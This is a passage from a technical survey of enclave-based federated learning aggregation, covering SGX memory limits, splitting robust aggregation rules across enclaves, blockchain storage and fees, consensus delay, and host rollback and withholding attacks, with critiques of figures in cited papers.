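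According to *TEE-based decentralized recommender systems* (2022), only 93.5 MB of the 128 MB is usable, and all the enclaves on a machine share it. With that much memory, fifty ResNet18 updates need 23 loads. A second enclave on the same machine adds no memory, so a group that needs more memory has to use more machines.

### Paging and how to avoid it

An enclave can use more memory than SGX protects, because SGX moves data in and out of protected memory in 4 KB pages. The processor encrypts a page that the enclave isn't using, and the operating system puts it in ordinary memory. When the enclave needs that page again, the program pauses while the operating system fetches it. The processor then decrypts the page and checks that it is the latest copy and hasn't been altered.

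These interruptions, called page faults, slow programs severely. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for server enclaves, found in simulations that page faults on 0.02% of instructions cut performance by about 82%. A program slowed that much takes about 5.6 times as long, so each fault takes as much time as roughly 23,000 ordinary instructions. The simulated workloads weren't federated learning, and an aggregation program reads its data in a more predictable order than most programs.

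FedAvg can avoid most paging with a running total. The enclave decrypts one update $V_k$ at a time and adds it to a sum $A$, weighted by the client's number of examples $n_k$:

$$A \leftarrow A + n_k V_k, \qquad N \leftarrow N + n_k$$

After the last update, $A/N$ is the new global model. For ResNet18, the enclave holds one total and one update, together about 85 MB, however many participants there are. For BERT, the total alone is too big to fit, but the enclave can work in slices, for example by averaging the first tenth of everyone's update and sending out the result before starting on the second tenth. Clients have to encrypt each slice separately, because an enclave can't safely use part of an AES-GCM ciphertext before verifying all of it.

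The host can even add up the updates outside the enclave. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) notes that loading large encrypted updates into an enclave takes time, and suggests a homomorphic one-time pad. Each client adds a random number to every weight, the host sums the masked updates, and the enclave subtracts the sum of the random numbers. This solves the memory problem for FedAvg but, like Secure Aggregation, rules out robust aggregation.

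Robust rules need more memory. To find the median of one parameter over 50 participants, an enclave needs all 50 values, or 200 bytes. With 93.5 MB it can handle about 490,000 parameters at a time, so ResNet18's 11.18 million parameters take 23 slices. The total amount of data stays the same, but the program loads each slice once, in order, and doesn't page.

The trimmed mean needs less memory, because an enclave can read the updates one by one and keep only the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each parameter, plus a total of the rest. It therefore stores $2f+1$ numbers per parameter instead of $n$, or 11 instead of 50 with 50 participants and $f = 5$. The enclave must not add the extremes to the total and subtract them at the end, because an attacker could send a value so large that rounding would wipe out the honest values in the sum.

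SEAR, the enclave-based system that Wang and colleagues used in their filtering tests, also has to fit robust aggregation into limited SGX memory. To do this, Zhao and colleagues gave it two data storage modes and a sampling method that makes the search for malicious updates more efficient. The best storage layout depends on the aggregation rule. A median reads the same parameter from every client, so it runs fastest when those values are stored next to each other, while a running total reads one client's update from beginning to end.

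### ClientMax and LayerMax

Voltran can also divide aggregation among several enclaves. Wang and colleagues represent the updates as a matrix, with a row for each layer of the network and a column for each client, and describe two ways to split it.

In ClientMax, an enclave receives the same layer from as many clients as fit. Different enclaves handle different layers at the same time, and each sends its part of the global model to the blockchain. In LayerMax, all clients send their complete updates to one enclave. The updates wait in ordinary memory, and the enclave processes them in sequence, paging as it goes.

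| | ClientMax | LayerMax |
|---|---|---|
| Enclaves each client must attest | All those that handle part of its update | One |
| Order of work | In parallel | One part after another |
| Uploads to the blockchain | At least one per enclave | One, unless the model exceeds the transaction limit |
| If an enclave fails | Its part of the model is missing and the round waits | The whole aggregation starts again |

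A layer isn't a very convenient unit for splitting aggregation because layers vary widely in size. The largest layers in ResNet18 have about 2.36 million weights each, or 9.4 MB. One such layer from 50 participants requires 472 MB and fills at least four enclaves, while the smallest layers require a few kilobytes. Wang and colleagues let several enclaves share a layer, each with a different set of clients. In their illustration, one enclave has room for a layer from four clients, and the enclaves responsible for that layer compute its average together.

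This works for FedAvg, since partial sums from different groups of clients add up to the correct total. *Citadel* (2021), an earlier SGX system for collaborative training, relies on the same property to arrange its enclaves in a tree, because aggregating large updates in a single enclave doesn't scale. Citadel hides each update with a random mask, and the masks in a round add up to zero. If some enclaves are late, the last one to take part receives the sum of the unused masks, so the total is still correct.

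Splitting the clients among enclaves doesn't work for the median. Suppose nine clients are split evenly among three enclaves, each enclave computes the median of its clients' values, and the system takes the median of those three results. An ordinary median of all nine values would withstand four attackers, because they are a minority. But if two attackers are in one group and two in another, they control two of the three group medians and therefore the final result. An implementation of Voltran with a robust rule should instead divide a large layer by parameter, so that every enclave receives values from all the clients.

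Splitting the model also gives the host a new way to tamper with it. Each enclave submits its part with an index that clients use to put it in the right place. In the pseudocode for Voltran's storage contract, the signature check covers the ciphertext and the round but not the index, so a host could submit a valid part under the wrong index. ResNet18 has three layers of the same size, so clients might put one in place of another without getting an error. The enclave should sign the index too.

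The enclaves also have to agree on which clients took part. If a client's connection breaks after it has reached three of four enclaves, three quarters of the model will include its update and one quarter won't. FedAvg can probably tolerate this. With a robust rule, the missing update lowers $n$ for that quarter of the model, possibly below the minimum the rule requires. The enclaves can prevent this by comparing lists of participants before aggregating and using only clients whose updates have arrived in full.

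### One enclave against several

Wang and colleagues measured how long a ResNet18 round took, from sending the updates to storing the result on the blockchain. Only 10% of clients took part in each round, so a test with 500 clients had 50 participants per round. With 10 clients there was only one participant, so there was nothing to average.

| Clients | Participants per round | One enclave | Several enclaves | Speed-up |
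|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 60.7 s | 9.9 s | 6.1 times |
| 50 | 5 | 221.2 s | 24.0 s | 9.2 times |
| 100 | 10 | 279.6 s | 30.9 s | 9.0 times |
| 500 | 50 | 1,067.5 s | 106.4 s | 10.0 times |

The steps for one enclave and 100 clients add up to 249.6 seconds, but the table gives a total of 279.6, which may be a misprint. The other totals match their steps.

The speed-up is large but probably has little to do with enclave memory. With 500 clients, sending the updates took 1,018.5 of the 1,067.5 seconds, and aggregation took 46.4. Wang and colleagues attribute the speed-up to both lower bandwidth demands and less paging. But when one enclave did the aggregation, the time per update fell from 2.2 seconds for a single update to about 0.9 seconds for fifty. If paging were the main problem, that time should rise once the updates no longer fit in enclave memory.

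The network results are also hard to interpret. One enclave received about 2 MB per second, which is very slow for a server, while several enclaves together received about 21 MB per second. If Wang and colleagues used four enclaves, as they did in a related test on the same task, dividing the work evenly would not by itself explain a tenfold gain. The prototype's execution nodes also all ran on one server, so the experiment doesn't show how the system would behave on separate machines with their own connections, as ClientMax intends.

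The comparison with SEAR is also unreliable. Wang and colleagues report that a round with 500 clients took 1,032.8 seconds in SEAR and 279.6 in Voltran. But their measurements of Voltran with 500 clients are 106.4 seconds with several enclaves and 1,067.5 with one. Both the 279.6 seconds and the aggregation time of 10.2 seconds match the one-enclave results for 100 clients. With one enclave and 500 clients, Voltran was about as fast as SEAR, as expected, since the two systems do much the same thing.

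Adding enclaves also makes preparation longer, because each client has to attest all of them. For 500 clients, attestation took 191 seconds with one enclave and 679 seconds with four. The four-enclave time is about 5% of the 13,255 seconds that 50 rounds of training took, so the extra time is acceptable for a large model.

For a small model it isn't. Wang and colleagues also ran a network of about 85 KB with 10,000 clients:

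| Enclaves | Preparation | Communication | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,254 s | 65 s | 17.4 s |
| 4 | 4,825 s | 163 s | 2.7 s |

Four enclaves computed the average faster than one, but they needed so many more messages that communication and computation together took twice as long. Preparation time rose from 21 minutes to 80. At 10% participation, the updates in a round totaled about 85 MB, which even an old SGX machine can hold, so there was no reason to split them.

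Using more machines also makes failures more common. If each of 17 machines fails in 1% of rounds, about 16% of rounds lose at least one. Voltran's committee can replace a failed node, but the clients then have to attest the new enclave and agree on new keys. In simulations with ResNet18 and 100 clients, recovery took between 43 and 151 seconds, depending on how many nodes the system had and how many dropped out. A normal round with several enclaves took 31 seconds. Wang and colleagues suggest standby nodes and running the same work on more than one node. A standby saves the most time if the clients have attested it in advance.

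### Which filtering rules can be split

Wang and colleagues ran their small-network tasks in one enclave, so their tests of robust aggregation provide little evidence about whether a defence still works after Voltran divides the updates among enclaves. That can mostly be determined from the definitions of the aggregation rules.

The median and the trimmed mean are easy to split by parameter. If each enclave receives its assigned parameters from all participants, it can apply the rule on its own, and the combined result is identical to that of a single enclave.

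Krum is different because it compares whole updates. Take five clients, A to E, that each send two parameters, with $f = 1$, so that a score is the sum of the two smallest squared distances. One enclave receives the first parameter and another enclave receives the second:

| Client | Update | Score in enclave 1 | Score in enclave 2 | Score for the whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 9) | 5 | 74 | 79 |
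| B | (1, 4) | 2 | 13 | 23 |
| C | (2, 2) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| D | (4, 1) | 13 | 2 | 23 |
| E | (9, 0) | 74 | 5 | 79 |

When Krum runs on the whole updates, it selects C and returns (2, 2). If each enclave runs Krum separately, the first selects B and the second selects D. The result is (1, 1), which no client sent. With a real neural network, the global model would combine layers that different clients had trained separately. The model might still be usable, but Krum's proof doesn't cover such a combination.

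The enclaves can get the correct answer by sharing distances. A squared distance is a sum over parameters, so if the model is cut into $B$ blocks,

$$\lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2 = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \left\lVert V_i^{(b)} - V_j^{(b)} \right\rVert^2$$

where $V_i^{(b)}$ is the part of client $i$'s update that enclave $b$ holds. This leads to the following procedure:

1. Each enclave computes the squared distances between all pairs of clients for its own block.
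2. It sends these partial distances, encrypted, to one coordinating enclave.
3. The coordinating enclave adds them up, calculates the Krum scores and announces the winner.
4. Each enclave releases its block of the winner's update.

In the example, the distance between B and C is 1 in the first enclave and 4 in the second, which gives the correct total of 5. The enclaves have to share distances rather than scores because a client's nearest neighbours can differ from block to block. B's scores from the two enclaves add up to 15, but its true score is 23.

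This procedure is derived from Krum's definition. Neither Voltran nor SEAR describes it, and it has not been measured. Fifty participants form 1,225 pairs, so each enclave would send only about 10 KB of extra traffic. Multi-Krum works the same way, except that the coordinating enclave announces several winners and the other enclaves average the winners' blocks.

The closest existing system is FLAIRS, which uses enclaves on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can configure for a particular task. Li, Rieger and colleagues (2023), in *FLAIRS*, describe a filter that compares the directions of updates. For updates $d_i$ and $d_j$, measured as changes from the global model, it calculates

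$$1 - \frac{\sum_k d_{i,k}\, d_{j,k}}{\sqrt{\sum_k d_{i,k}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k d_{j,k}^2}}$$

These sums also run over parameters, so enclaves could add up partial results here too. FLAIRS itself divides the work by task, with one circuit computing lengths, another computing the products of pairs, and others finding outliers and averaging the remaining updates. Li and colleagues expect $m$ FPGAs to cut the running time by a factor of almost $m$.

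FLAIRS also compares every pair of updates efficiently. The first stage of the circuit keeps the first update and compares it with all the others as they stream past. The second stage keeps the second update and compares it with the rest, and so on. The chip therefore doesn't have to fetch each update from main memory again for every comparison. Li and colleagues argue that processor-based enclaves are too slow for rules like Krum, but the amount of work depends heavily on the number of participants. Fifty participants require 1,225 comparisons per parameter, and 500 require 124,750.

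The table shows what the enclaves must exchange if each holds some of the parameters from every client, and whether each enclave could instead handle some of the clients.

| Rule | Exchange when splitting by parameter | Can it split by client? |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Nothing | Yes, with partial sums |
| Median | Nothing | No |
| Trimmed mean | Nothing | Yes, if each enclave passes on its $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and the total of the rest |
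| Krum and Multi-Krum | Partial squared distances | Only if updates travel between enclaves |
| DiverseFL's checks | Partial products and squared lengths | Yes, since it judges each client separately |

Sharing distances makes split Krum more vulnerable to a broken enclave than a split median is. An attacker who breaks one enclave in a split median can corrupt only the parameters in that enclave. In split Krum, a broken enclave can report huge distances between honest clients and small ones between malicious clients. The coordinating enclave would then choose a malicious update, and every other enclave would release its part of that update.

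### Splitting for secrecy

A group may also want several enclaves so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't get complete updates. *Separation of Powers in Federated Learning* (Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues, 2021) describes TRUDA, a system built around this idea. The same team presented a later version as *DeTA* (2024). TRUDA doesn't use a blockchain, and it runs its aggregators inside AMD SEV, a TEE that protects whole virtual machines.

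The clients share a secret map that randomly assigns each parameter to an aggregator. They use it to split their updates into fragments, then shuffle the numbers in each fragment. All the clients use the same shuffled order, which changes every round, so the aggregators can average matching numbers without knowing which parameters they represent. The clients then undo the shuffling and reassemble the model.

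This is meant to stop attacks that reconstruct training data. In a typical attack, the attacker starts with a random picture $x'$ and label $y'$ and computes the gradient they would produce. It then adjusts both to minimise

$$\left\lVert \nabla L(x', y') - \nabla L(x, y) \right\rVert^2$$

where the second gradient is the one the client sent. When the two match, $x'$ often looks like the client's real picture $x$. The attacker has to know which number belongs to which parameter, or it can't compare the gradients. Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues reproduced three attacks of this kind, and none could reconstruct the data when TRUDA had split and shuffled the updates.

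ClientMax also divides each update, but it gives much weaker protection. A Voltran enclave receives complete layers in their normal order, and some layers reveal a lot by themselves. In McMahan and colleagues' example, the gradient for a text model's input layer shows which words the user typed, so an attacker could learn those words by breaking only the enclave that holds that layer.

TRUDA's protection depends on the clients keeping the map and the shuffling key secret. Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues assume that clients are benign and don't collude, which is a poor fit for a system with Byzantine clients. One malicious client could give the key to an attacker who has broken an aggregator. With four aggregators, the attacker would then have about 2.8 million numbers from each ResNet18 update in the right order. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 numbers, so a quarter of the gradient could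 well be enough to reconstruct the picture.

Shuffling is compatible with the median and the trimmed mean. Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues also list Krum, mistakenly, among the rules that work one parameter at a time and that TRUDA supports without changes. Shuffling a complete update doesn't affect Krum, because the distance between two updates stays the same when both are reordered in the same way. But when several aggregators hold separate fragments, they need to combine their distances as described above.

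In TRUDA, an attestation server checks all the aggregators and gives them their secrets on behalf of the clients. This avoids the hundreds or thousands of separate checks that slowed Voltran's preparation, but every client has to trust the server. Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues also suggest running aggregators in different places and on different makes of TEE. A flaw in one manufacturer's processors would then expose only some of an update's fragments, whereas it could expose all of them if the enclaves were identical.

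### Whether memory is still the limit

Current servers don't have the 128 MB limit. *SeSeMI* (2024), a system for running models in enclaves, used Intel Xeon Gold 5317 processors with 64 GB of enclave memory, 500 times as much. Voltran's Xeon Gold 6330 is from the same generation and presumably supports a similar amount. Fifty ResNet18 updates would fill about 3% of 64 GB, and fifty BERT updates would also fit, at 19.5 GB. Wang and colleagues don't report their server's enclave memory setting, but the hardware probably didn't have the limit that their splitting strategy was designed to overcome. This would explain why aggregation in one enclave showed no sign of heavy paging.

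Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, often called confidential virtual machines. They encrypt a virtual machine's ordinary memory, so an aggregator can use most of the server's memory. SEV-SNP also protects memory against tampering, unlike the first version of SEV, which TRUDA used. However, clients have to trust more software, because the protected area includes an operating system as well as the aggregation program.

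*Private Computation Space* (Lei, Abid and colleagues, 2026) describes a federated learning system for farms that aggregates updates in confidential virtual machines in a public cloud. It has run for six months on plant images from three farms in New York and for ten months on data from ten weather stations in California. The TEE added less than 2% to the total training time, but that total includes training on the clients, which are slow Raspberry Pi computers, so the slowdown of the aggregation step alone could be larger. Lei and colleagues assume that participants don't send malicious updates, so the deployment doesn't test robust aggregation rules.

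Memory can still run short. *SeSeMI* points out that several large models on one machine can strain the memory of even the newer enclaves, and language models are now much larger than BERT. An update for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so fifty updates take 700 GB. One 64 GB enclave could still compute the median by processing the updates in 11 slices, but receiving the data over a 10-gigabit connection would take more than nine minutes per round. Ten machines, each with its own connection, could receive it in about one minute.

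## Ledger storage and delay

Every client needs the newly aggregated global model before it can start the next round. A ledger can deliver the model itself or hold only a hash of a model stored on another machine. This choice determines how much data each ledger node has to keep and strongly affects how long a round takes.

### What goes on the ledger

Suppose 50 clients each send a ResNet18 update of 42.64 MB, and ten ledger nodes each keep a full copy of the record.

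| Stored each round | One node | Ten nodes | Ten nodes after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the updates | 2.13 GB | 21.3 GB | 1.07 TB |
| The encrypted global model | 42.6 MB | 426 MB | 21.3 GB |
| A hash of the global model | 32 bytes | 320 bytes | 16 KB |

A signature of the kind Voltran uses adds 64 bytes per node to the last row.

*Trustworthy Federated Learning via Blockchain* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) stores every update in the block along with the global model, the option that takes the most storage. Its servers have no enclaves, so the other servers can check an aggregation only by repeating it, which requires the original updates. Storing the updates in the block also lets every server read them.

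With an enclave, the nodes can check a signature instead, so they don't need the updates. DIST-FL also aggregates before it appends anything to its ledger. Encrypted updates on the ledger would be useless to nodes that can't decrypt them, and they would be a lasting risk because nobody can delete them. Someone who stole a session key years later could still read the update it protects.

Voltran stores the encrypted global model on the blockchain, while most other designs store only a hash or a similar reference there. According to *A Lifecycle Cost Analysis of Smart-Contract-Coordinated Federated Learning Marketplaces* (2026), nearly all blockchain-based federated learning systems keep the models off the blockchain because neural networks are too large to store on it.

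### What a hash can't do

A hash is enough to detect tampering, because a client can hash the model it downloads and compare the result with the ledger. Voltran could switch to this method quite easily by having the enclave sign the hash and round number. The storage contract would check the signature as before. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025), a system for filtering malicious updates, records a 32-byte hash of each client's update in this way.

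A hash can't replace a missing file. In *AuditFL* (2026), the ledger nodes check that a file's identifier has the right format and belongs to the right round, but they never fetch the file, so they can accept the hash of a model that nobody can download. If a client's update is missing when aggregation closes, AuditFL continues without it. That is reasonable for one update among 50, but nobody can start the next round without the global model. A host with the only copy of that model could halt training, just as a central server could.

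A group can guard against this by requiring signed receipts from several storage machines before the contract accepts a hash. If at most $f$ of the machines are dishonest, $f+1$ receipts guarantee that at least one honest machine has the file. Clients can also pass the model to one another, because they can check any copy against the hash.

One advantage of storing files outside the ledger is that the group can delete them. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) describes a system designed for 10,000 clients that each upload 2 MB per round, for a total of 20 GB. After aggregation, the system can delete the updates and keep only the 80 MB global model. The paper estimates that storage costs about 10 cents per round, compared with $2 to $5 for running the committee that aggregates the updates.

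### Fees on a public blockchain

Ethereum measures computation and storage in units called gas, and users pay for each unit at a market price. Storing a new 32-byte value takes about 20,000 gas, so storing a ResNet18 model would take about 27 billion. At 20 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit and $3,000 per ether, this would cost $1.6 million per round. *DICE* (2026), a system for adapting pretrained models, notes that gas use is largely independent of model size when the model is stored off the blockchain.

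Several systems that keep models off the chain report their gas use. *ChainLearn* (2026) measured a round with three hospitals, and Tertulino and colleagues measured one with ten. FLAI, the peer-rating protocol, records scores and a model hash and pays the clients. *SettleFL* (2026) handles only reward payments, and its more expensive version checks a proof in every round. The table converts all of their gas figures using the same prices.

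| System | Gas per round | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *ChainLearn*, 3 hospitals | 901,265 | $54 |
| Tertulino and colleagues, 10 hospitals | about 470,000 | $28 |
| FLAI | about 210,000 | $13 |
| *SettleFL*, with a proof every round | 281,000 | $17 |
| *SettleFL*, without | 63,000 | $4 |

The table isn't a ranking, because these systems do different jobs. FLAI's average of 210,000 gas looks too low for a large group. Yune and Balan simulated up to 500 clients, and dividing 210,000 gas among 500 payments leaves 420 for each. Changing a single stored value on Ethereum takes thousands, so their average probably comes from much smaller rounds.

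Even hashes become expensive if every client submits its own. A typical submission in Tertulino and colleagues' system takes about 47,000 gas, and a round with 5,000 phones would cost about $14,000. The enclave could instead hash the clients' hashes together in pairs until one remains, and record only that one. A client would then need 13 other hashes to check that its update is included.

### Where the time goes

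The length of a round is roughly the sum of five parts:

$$T_{\text{round}} = T_{\text{training}} + T_{\text{upload}} + T_{\text{enclave}} + T_{\text{consensus}} + T_{\text{download}}$$

The slowest participant determines the training and upload times, unless the system stops waiting for it. Wang and colleagues timed upload, enclave work and consensus separately in Voltran. In their ResNet18 test with 500 clients and one enclave, the blockchain took 2.6 of the 1,067.5 seconds, or about 0.2%.

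Their total training times give an idea of the rest. Fifty rounds with four enclaves took between 1,622 and 13,255 seconds, depending on the number of clients. Dividing by 50 and subtracting the three timed steps leaves training and download:

| Clients | Average round | Upload, enclaves and blockchain | Training and download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.4 s | 9.9 s | 22.5 s |
| 50 | 55.3 s | 24.0 s | 31.3 s |
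| 100 | 69.9 s | 30.9 s | 39.0 s |
| 500 | 265.1 s | 106.4 s | 158.7 s |

The split is approximate because the two sets of measurements may not have used exactly the same set-up. Training time grows with the number of clients only because Wang and colleagues simulated all the clients on one server. Real clients train in parallel on their own machines, so the last column would grow much less.

Wang and colleagues contradict themselves when they write that sending the result to the blockchain takes "the vast majority of the time" and then that the same step is negligible for the ResNet models. The first statement refers to "the model transmission phase", so they probably meant sending the updates to the enclave. The measurements for ResNet18 support this reading.

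For small models, waiting for the next block takes much longer than aggregation. Aggregating a 43 KB model for 100 clients takes about 31 milliseconds, while Fabric, the blockchain in Voltran's prototype, produces a block every two seconds by default.

Encryption on the client adds very little. On a high-end device, a recommendation task took 6.81 minutes with Voltran and 6.72 minutes without it.

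### Enclave work, from a small network to BERT

Wang and colleagues also compared aggregation times in Voltran and plain federated learning. Because 10% of clients participated, the results for 100 clients involve ten updates. The MLP is a small, fully connected network, and the CNN is a small image network.

| Model | Size of one update | 10 clients, plain / Voltran | 50 clients, plain / Voltran | 100 clients, plain / Voltran |
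|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 42.58 KB | 0.27 / 4.62 ms | 0.52 / 15.01 ms | 0.83 / 31.33 ms |
| CNN | 85.31 KB | 0.60 / 6.91 ms | 0.94 / 26.13 ms | 1.61 / 53.32 ms |
| BERT | 390.16 MB | 0.41 / 1.66 s | 1.42 / 5.91 s | 1.94 / 8.65 s |

The gap between Voltran's running time and that of plain aggregation grows in seconds with the size of the model, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but the ratio shrinks. With 100 clients, Voltran takes 38 times as long as plain aggregation for the MLP and 4.5 times as long for BERT. Some of the enclave's overhead is probably fixed, so it matters less when there is more data to process.

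The BERT times are surprisingly short. Ten updates contain 3.9 GB, so Voltran processed about 450 MB per second, while one enclave processed about 46 MB per second in the ResNet18 test with 500 clients. The BERT test probably used several enclaves in parallel, so one enclave might need well over a minute for the same work.

### The missing traffic

Voltran also sends the global model to the blockchain. Wang and colleagues state that this extra traffic equals the size of one model, but their table shows much less. For ResNet18 with ten clients, of which one takes part, it lists 42,640 KB for plain federated learning and 44,772 KB for Voltran, a difference of 2,132 KB, or 5% of a model. The difference is also 5% for the other three models, whatever the number of clients. Encryption doesn't shrink a model to a twentieth of its size, so the error is probably in the table, not the text.

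Even one model is an underestimate when the blockchain has several nodes, because each node receives a copy. For ResNet18, ten nodes receive 426 MB in total. This adds 20% to the 2.13 GB that 50 clients upload, but it is ten times the upload of a single client. The table also omits the clients' downloads, which both systems need.

### Consensus among edge servers

Yang and colleagues provide formulas for the consensus step. In their system, devices send their updates to a nearby edge server, the primary, and several other servers check its work using PBFT. A round has eight steps:

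1. The devices train their models.
2. They upload signed updates to the primary.
3. The primary checks the signatures, aggregates the updates with Multi-Krum and packs everything into a block.
4. It sends the block to the other servers, which check all the signatures and repeat the aggregation.
5. The other servers tell everyone that they accept the block.
6. All the servers confirm that enough others have accepted it.
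7. The other servers report to the primary that they have stored the block.
8. The devices download the global model.

Let $K$ be the number of devices and $s$ the size of a model, so the block has a size of $(K+1)s$. Steps 5 to 7 use only short messages of size $m$. If every link has speed $R$ and every server has a processor of speed $F$, the formulas for steps 4 to 7 add up to

$$T_{\text{consensus}} = \frac{(K+1)s + 3m}{R} + \frac{\sigma + (K+6f+4)\rho}{F}$$

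Here $\sigma$ is the number of processor cycles for aggregation, $\rho$ is the number for making or checking a signature, and $f$ is the number of faulty servers the system tolerates.

With 50 devices, ten servers and $f = 3$, each round's delay includes 72 signature operations, which a modern processor finishes in a fraction of a second. The block's size is a bigger problem because, for ResNet18, the block contains 51 models, or 2.17 GB, and takes 17 seconds to send over a link of one gigabit per second. A block containing only the global model would take a third of a second.

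The formula assumes that the primary can send the block to all the other servers at the same time. Over a cable, it may have to send nine copies through one connection. Sending the block with all the updates would then take 157 seconds, and sending the one with only the global model would take about three.

Yang and colleagues simulated four servers and ten devices within a circle of 100 metres, sharing the same radio spectrum. They trained a reinforcement-learning program to divide bandwidth and transmission power among the machines. It did slightly better than the best of a million random divisions. The delay still increased as the number of devices rose from 10 to 60, partly because the block grew. Their formulas also leave out failures. If the primary server cheats, the others reject its block, choose a new primary and restart the training round.

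### Which blockchain to use

Wang and colleagues ran the MLP, the CNN, ResNet18 and ResNet50 on different blockchains:

| Blockchain | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private Ethereum | Unmodified | Unsuitable for the ResNet models, which need thousands of blocks |
| Fabric | A block every 2 seconds | Handles all four models with little delay |
| Modified Fabric | A block every second, up to 60 MB | Handles all four models with little delay |
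| Tendermint | Block size adjusts to the data | Less than one second of delay per round |

At Ethereum's usual 12 seconds per block, even 1,000 blocks would take more than three hours. A modified Fabric block can hold a whole ResNet18 model, but ResNet50, at 81.2 MB, needs two blocks.

The Tendermint result depends on a fast network. Sending ResNet50 to another node within a second requires a connection of about 650 megabits per second, which is realistic in a data centre but less so between hospitals.

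Kalapaaking and colleagues report even shorter delays. With five ledger nodes, verifying the global model took 60 milliseconds and adding it to the blockchain took 100. With 20 nodes, these times rose to 180 and 230 milliseconds. They don't state which model they used, but it can't have been VGG-16 unless the nodes had very fast connections, because sending its 552 MB in 230 milliseconds requires about 19 gigabits per second.

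Their measurements of the delay added by the enclave are also hard to reconcile. For the small LeNet network, they report that SGX added an average of 1.2 seconds to aggregation. But in another test with the same network, SGX slowed the entire federated learning process by only 70 to 91 milliseconds. The second result is more plausible for such a small model.

FLAI's prototype produced a block every five seconds on a local test blockchain. Its enclave took 11 to 18 milliseconds to score each client. Scoring 500 clients one after another would take 5.5 to 9 seconds, so scoring could delay a large round more than waiting for the next block would.

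### Secret Network's limits

Akram and colleagues tested their contract on Secret Network's public test network, which is closer to real conditions than a private blockchain is.

| Task | Clients | Size of one update | Submitting an update | Running the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart arrhythmia | 10 | 13.67 KB | 4.0 to 4.2 s | 0.10 to 0.12 s |
| MNIST | 15 | 19.42 KB | 4.1 to 4.2 s | 2.61 to 3.48 s |

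Secret Network also uses Tendermint, but it took four seconds to store less than 20 KB, while Wang and colleagues stored models of more than 80 MB in under one second. The consensus protocol therefore can't be the only reason for the delay. A public network has to reach validators in many places and share its blocks among all its users.

The updates are so small partly because of quantisation. The contract needs whole numbers, so clients multiply each parameter by a fixed factor and round the result. With a factor of 1,000, 0.12345 becomes 123, which the client later reads as 0.123. Each parameter took 16 bits in the medical test. For the MNIST test, Akram and colleagues used only two bits, which allow four values. At 16 bits, the MNIST model's 79,510 parameters would have taken 159 KB.

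Storage fees are a bigger obstacle. If the first update in the buffer costs $x$, the second costs $2x$ and the $N$th costs $Nx$. A full buffer costs

$$x + 2x + \cdots + Nx = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}\,x$$

Ten updates therefore cost $55x$ in total, and 50 cost $1{,}275x$. The last of the 50 clients pays 50 times as much as the first to store the same amount of data, so clients have a reason to rush to submit. The fee probably grows because the contract reads and rewrites the entire buffer whenever an update arrives. If so, storing each update as a separate entry would keep the fee roughly constant.

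When the fee becomes too high, Secret Network rejects the transaction and the client's update is lost. Akram and colleagues warn that rejected updates could keep the buffer from ever filling, and the contract would then never aggregate. They name the fees as an obstacle to using the system with much larger datasets. A ResNet18 update would take 2.8 MB even at two bits per parameter, about 140 times as much as their MNIST update.

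### Model sizes and round lengths

The modified Fabric chain can store at most 60 MB per second, which gives a rough upper limit for a private ledger. The next table shows the shortest time it would need for a round with 50 clients, if the network can deliver a full block to every node each second.

| Model | All the updates | Encrypted global model | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 85 KB | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
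| ResNet18, 42.64 MB | 36 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| BERT, 390 MB | 5.4 min | 7 s | 1 s |
| 7 billion parameters, 14 GB | 3.2 hours | 3.9 min | 1 s |

Storing all the updates makes sense only for models of up to a few megabytes, and only if the nodes have to repeat the aggregation. A group could tolerate 36 seconds per round for ResNet18, but probably not a terabyte of storage for 50 rounds of training.

Storing the encrypted global model on a private ledger is a good choice for models of up to about 100 MB and rounds of a minute or more. The ledger then adds only a few seconds to each round, and clients can download the model from any node. BERT is near the practical limit because, although its delay of seven seconds per round is acceptable, ten nodes would together accumulate 195 GB over 50 rounds.

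For anything larger, and for almost any model on a public blockchain, the ledger should store only a hash. Ethereum's 12-second blocks suit rounds of several minutes, but a small model like Tertulino and colleagues' trains in five seconds, so its users would spend most of each round waiting. With a very large model, moving the files takes far longer than recording the hash. A client with a one-gigabit-per-second connection needs almost two minutes to download 14 GB. If 50 clients download it from one storage machine with the same connection speed, the last one finishes after more than an hour and a half.

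## Rollback, replay and withheld updates

The timings so far are for machines that pass on every message they receive and run each round once. An enclave can't force its host to do either, because the host controls when the enclave runs and is its only connection to the network and the disk. Wu and colleagues show that a malicious host can use this position to bias the global model and read individual updates, even if the enclave's hardware and program work as designed. Their system, DIST-FL, spreads aggregation over several servers to prevent both attacks.

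### What the host controls

A host can't read or forge a client's encrypted update, but can withhold it. The enclave can't distinguish a host withholding an update from a phone losing its connection.

The host can also roll the enclave back to an old saved state, or fork it by running two copies from the same state. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with the messaging service Signal, which lets users recover their keys with a short PIN. An enclave counts wrong guesses and stops accepting them after a set number. A malicious cloud provider could make some guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and continue guessing.

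In federated learning, a rollback lets the host repeat the selection of participants until it likes the outcome. Suppose the enclave draws 50 of 100 clients at random. A host that wants to exclude one particular client needs two draws on average, and excluding five particular clients takes about 36. Excluding all 25 truck owners in Wu and colleagues' example would take about two billion draws, so the host could much more easily accept any draw and withhold the truck owners' updates.

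The host doesn't need to know beforehand which clients have pictures of trucks. It can aggregate, test the resulting model, roll back, leave out a different group of clients and compare the results. After enough repetitions, it knows roughly which clients hold which kinds of data.

Withholding updates can also remove the honest majority that a robust rule relies on. If 10 of 50 participants are malicious and the host withholds 30 honest updates, half of the remaining 20 updates come from malicious participants.

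### Recovering an update by subtraction

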